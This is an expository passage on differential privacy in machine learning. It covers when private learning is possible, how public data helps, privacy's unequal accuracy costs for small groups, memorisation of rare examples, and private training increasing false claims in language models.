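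Unlike some classification tasks, estimating a whole distribution never becomes impossible because of approximate privacy. Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026), in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable*, prove that any class of distributions that can be learned to any desired accuracy without privacy can also be learned under approximate privacy. Their algorithm splits the data into blocks, estimates the distribution from each block, and draws an artificial dataset from each estimate using shared random numbers. When the estimates are close, most of these datasets are identical, so the algorithm can privately release the most common one and learn from it.

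This does not contradict the result for cutoffs. A non-private learner can find a cutoff without knowing how the readings are distributed, but a private learner needs some of that knowledge to decide which cutoffs to consider. On the real line, no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate every possible distribution. The theorem also does not show that the gap closes. If the non-private sample size grows like 1/α², the theorem's upper bound on the private sample size grows like 1/α⁴.

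### What restores learning

The simplest remedy is to round the data. Rounding blood pressure to whole numbers between 1 and 300 leaves 300 possible cutoffs, and the additional mistakes at ε = 1 fall from 95 to about 17. Limiting readings to an interval without rounding them does not help, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains as many possible cutoffs as the whole line. Rounding can misclassify people whose readings round to the same value as the true cutoff, so it works when no single rounded value covers a large share of the population.

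Privacy increases the sample size more when records have several features. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that a class on a finite domain needs on the order of VC·ln X examples at fixed accuracy and privacy, where VC is the class's VC dimension and X is now the number of possible records. For a linear rule with ten features, each with 256 levels, the VC dimension is 11 and ln X is about 55. By this bound, the private learner needs about 55 times as many examples as the non-private one, ignoring constants.

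Public records can replace the rounding. In semi-private learning, the learner has private labelled examples and some unlabelled public ones from the same population. *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (Block, Bun and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work showing that every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable when the number of public examples is proportional to the VC dimension. The number of private examples needed is then also proportional to the VC dimension, as it is without privacy.

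The public examples show which rules differ enough to matter. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 blood pressure readings from volunteers, without diagnoses. These readings divide the real line into 1,001 intervals, and the learner keeps one candidate cutoff from each. The exponential mechanism uses the private data to choose among the 1,001 candidates, with at most about 20 additional mistakes at ε = 1. Most of the intervals hold about 0.1% of the population, so ignoring the other cutoffs loses little accuracy. A few public records make this otherwise impossible task possible, though they help much less with estimating averages. Pretraining on public images similarly narrows down what the private data has to determine.

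The list of candidates grows exponentially with the VC dimension, so this method is too slow for richer classes. Block and colleagues give faster algorithms that call a non-private training program a limited number of times, but these need more data. For classification, the number of private samples they need grows with the square of the VC dimension. The public data may come from a somewhat different population, provided no kind of record is more common in the private data by more than a fixed factor. If this assumption fails, accuracy can suffer but the privacy guarantee still holds.

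### Generating and identifying a language

*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that privacy affects two closely related language problems very differently. In both, a language is a set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. In the generation problem, the algorithm outputs a string after each one it sees, and from some point on, every output must be a new string in the language. In the identification problem, the algorithm must eventually name the language and never change its answer again. Privacy with δ = 0 protects each revealed string against an observer who sees all the outputs.

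Private generation is possible for every list of languages, even an infinite one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it can require many more strings. For some lists of k languages, one string is enough without privacy, while a private algorithm needs on the order of k/ε strings. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that means on the order of 10,000. Mehrotra and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this growth up to logarithmic factors.

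Private identification can be impossible even with only two candidate languages, such as one containing all whole numbers and one containing only the even ones. Without privacy, the algorithm answers "even" until it sees an odd number, then switches for good. A private algorithm cannot switch because of a single string, and the adversary can reveal the odd numbers so rarely that the algorithm keeps making mistakes. The same problem arises whenever two languages share infinitely many strings and one has only finitely many strings that the other lacks.

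If the strings are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, odd numbers keep appearing at a steady rate, and the evidence eventually outweighs the noise. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that private identification is then possible for exactly the lists that allow it without privacy.

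## Rare groups and rare facts in large datasets

A private model can match a non-private one on average and still be much worse for a small group. Suppose the health agency has surveyed a million people, and 100 of them have a rare disease. It publishes the share who have had the infection, both for everyone and for these 100 people, and it spends ε = 0.1 on each figure. If the list of people with the disease is public, only the answers need protection, and the formula for one average gives, for p = 0.5:

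| Estimate | People | Sampling error | Privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole survey | 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.0014 points |
| People with the disease | 100 | 5 points | 14 points |

The noise on the count is about 14 people in both rows, which is negligible among a million answers but large among 100. The group's total error is about 15 percentage points, but this adds only 0.0015 points to the average error over the whole population because only one person in 10,000 has the disease.

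More data helps if the group grows with the dataset. At ε = 0.1 the two errors are equal for a group of 800. A random survey needs eight million people to include 800 with this disease. In general, it needs 8/(ε²s) people for the errors to be equal in a group that makes up a share s of the population. The agency could instead recruit 700 more patients directly. But if a larger survey mainly brings in new small groups, such as patients with other rare diseases, some groups will always have too few members.

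### Why accurate models memorise single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that such small groups can strongly affect overall accuracy. He treats the data as a mixture of N subpopulations, one of which might be photographs of one bird species from one angle. All examples in a subpopulation have the same label, and in the hardest case the other subpopulations give no information about that label. The learner knows roughly how the subpopulations' frequencies are distributed but not which subpopulation has which frequency.

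Suppose a subpopulation has only one example in a dataset of n. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising that example's label makes the model right on about 1/n of all new cases. If the example is an outlier that will never recur, memorising it gains nothing. A learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so the most accurate learner memorises both.

Feldman proves that each such example the model gets wrong adds an expected error of

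τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. The total cost of not memorising is τ₁ times the number of single examples the model gets wrong. It therefore depends on the share of the data that comes from subpopulations seen once.

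Feldman's main example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that guesses among ten labels for subpopulations seen only once is wrong nine times in ten, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because some subpopulations are missing from the data.

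Differential privacy limits memorisation. Changing the label of one example can change the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. If all ten labels were equally likely beforehand, a private model predicts the label of a single example correctly with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ, which is about 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. In the Zipf example, a private model at ε = 1 therefore has an error at least 5.9 points above the best possible. Above ε = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits accuracy.

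Privacy also limits accuracy on subpopulations with a few examples. When δ = 0, accuracy on a subpopulation with ℓ examples is at most e^(ℓε)/10, so at ε = 0.1 a private model is right at most 27% of the time on a subpopulation with ten examples. Together, the subpopulations with one to ten examples put the error at least 21 percentage points above the best possible.

### When more data removes the cost

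The table shows how many percentage points of error are added by limiting memorisation of single examples in a ten-class problem with Zipf frequencies. The limit corresponds to ε = ln 6 ≈ 1.8 with δ = 0. Feldman calculates the first two figures for 5,000 subpopulations, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Examples (n) | 5,000 subpopulations | As many subpopulations as examples |
|---|---|---|
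| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 200,000 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | 2.6 |

With a fixed set of subpopulations, even the rarest eventually has many examples, and the accuracy gap between private and non-private models closes quickly. If the population becomes harder as n grows because new subpopulations keep appearing, the gap shrinks only like 1/ln n, and a hundred times as much data removes less than a third of it.

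The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the rare cases recur. Feldman shows that if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation barely reduces accuracy, however many there are, because nearly all of them are outliers.

How well this describes real data depends on how much a model can infer about one subpopulation from others. A network that has learned what birds look like may recognise a species it has never seen, in which case it does not need to memorise. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets and found that removing the memorised examples lowered accuracy significantly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports similar support from language tasks, but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

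### Small classes in neural networks

In Feldman's example, two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. Limiting memorisation lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, had measured the same kind of difference in neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

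Their clearest experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits. They cut the number of images of "8" from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained with ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Accuracy on "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 77% | 98% |

If the test set had the same mix of digits as the training set, under 1% of it would be "8"s, and the 20-point accuracy loss on "8" would lower average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

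Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on "8" to 93%, but the two together lowered it much further. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The network was still bad at recognising them, so their gradients were long, and clipping removed most of that length. Late in training, the average gradient for "8" still had a length of about 110 before clipping, compared with 11 for the common digits. Long gradients can outweigh the noise if they are not clipped, and even short gradients are eventually enough to train the network if there is no noise.

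Larger batches narrowed the difference but raised ε, because the dataset stayed the same size. With only 50 images of "8", the private network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in other data. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English lost more on the latter. Group size was not the only factor, since in a set of nature photographs the private model did well on reptiles, a fairly small class. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis of small networks, identifies two causes besides a group's share of the data, which are clipping and the strength of the group's distinguishing features.

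### What tuning can fix

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tuned the MNIST learning rate for the private model, but many later studies reused settings that worked well for non-private training. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that this practice was the main cause of the unequal losses and that tuning the private model itself could avoid them.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for each. With the non-private settings, DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and widened the accuracy difference between groups on four. Tuning the private model raised overall accuracy on all six. It narrowed the difference between groups on three, but returned it to the non-private level on only one, a set of criminal records used to predict re-arrest. Tuning did not narrow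 the difference on the faces and the digits, where one class again had about 90% of its images removed.

So poor settings explain only part of the unequal loss. The results also depend on the measure. On income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. As in the earlier image studies, the stated ε leaves out the privacy loss from tuning.

Changing how gradients are clipped helps in some cases. Adaptive clipping can lower the clipping limit so far that it cuts off most of the gradients from small or easily confused classes. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit and reports significantly higher accuracy on the worst class. Public pretraining may help more, since the network then has less to learn from each small group. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness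 in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on medical images and found that performance differences between demographic groups were no larger than in non-private models.

### Convex models: the difference shrinks with n

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for convex models, the unequal accuracy losses across groups fade as the dataset grows. It compares a private linear classifier with the non-private one that minimises the same loss function. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

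The distance between the private and non-private models' parameters is at most of order √d/(μnε) up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters and μ the strength of the penalty. A small change in the parameters can alter predictions only for people close to the boundary between the classes. A group's accuracy therefore changes by at most a constant times that distance, and the constant is small if the model classifies most of the group's members by a wide margin. The bound on this change in accuracy falls like √d/n.

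The table gives their upper bounds, which hold with 99% probability at ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². The first dataset contains attributes of celebrity photographs, and the second contains US census survey records. The groups are men and women.

| Dataset | Training records | Change in overall accuracy | Change in a group's accuracy relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| celebA | 182,339 | at most 4.9 points | at most 9.8 points |
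| folktables | 1,498,050 | at most 0.13 points | at most 0.26 points |

The bounds become informative at about 100,000 records. Mangold and colleagues also trained 100 private models at each dataset size. The actual differences followed the same trend as the bounds but were much smaller.

A group's size does not appear directly in this bound because every group uses the same few parameters, which the private method learns from all the records. A group of 100 can benefit from a million other people's data if the same rule suits everyone. But in Feldman's hardest case, nobody else's data helps. The classifiers here have at most 39 features, so the non-private one cannot memorise rare subpopulations either, which leaves less accuracy to lose when training privately.

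The result guarantees only that privacy adds little unfairness, and the non-private model may already treat the groups unequally. Mangold and colleagues also used a penalty of μ = 1, far stronger than the penalties that worked best on the Adult income data, so their non-private model may not be the most accurate one available.

### Rare facts in language models

A language model needs to know many facts that appear in only a few documents. In September 2026 Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private training makes language models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, using LoRA on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science, all newer than GPT-J's training data. They then gave the model a title, had it write the article, and used a second language model to split the text into claims and check each against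 the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Non-private fine-tuning raised the score by 4 to 5 points, while private fine-tuning raised it by about 1.5 points on science and almost not at all on AI, where the model started with less knowledge. The differences between private and non-private models are statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among the better articles, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. The automatic checker's results often differed from the students'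 on individual claims, but both checks found more unsupported claims in the private model's text.

Loss would not have revealed this problem, because on many science topics the private model at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private one but generated more false claims. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, since scores on 250 older Wikipedia articles hardly changed.

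Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma, which also trails non-private models on standard benchmarks, scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On science it did no better than GPT-2, a 2019 model that is older than the articles. As with the benchmarks, these models differ in other ways besides privacy, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

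Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the rarity of facts explains the errors by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass over the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives both 7 and 30 as the threshold. A randomly initialised GPT-2 needed even more repetitions. The 30 facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, and small private datasets require a lot of noise, so the thresholds may be lower in large-scale training.

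These results support rarity as part of the explanation, but a model that had only failed to learn a fact could write something vague rather than false. Noise also spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues measured this spread in the fine-tuned models and found that it grew as ε fell. They also built a toy model that counts which word follows which, and trained it on 200 statements drawn from 2,000 true ones. The more Laplace noise they added to the counts, the more false statements the model generated.

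Rare facts lead to errors even without privacy. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies must make false statements at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Like Feldman's share of examples seen once, this share estimates how much of the population is missing from the data. More text reduces it if the set of facts is fixed, but new people, products and events keep adding facts that few documents mention. A private model cannot do much better on a fact in a single record than if that record were missing, however large the dataset.
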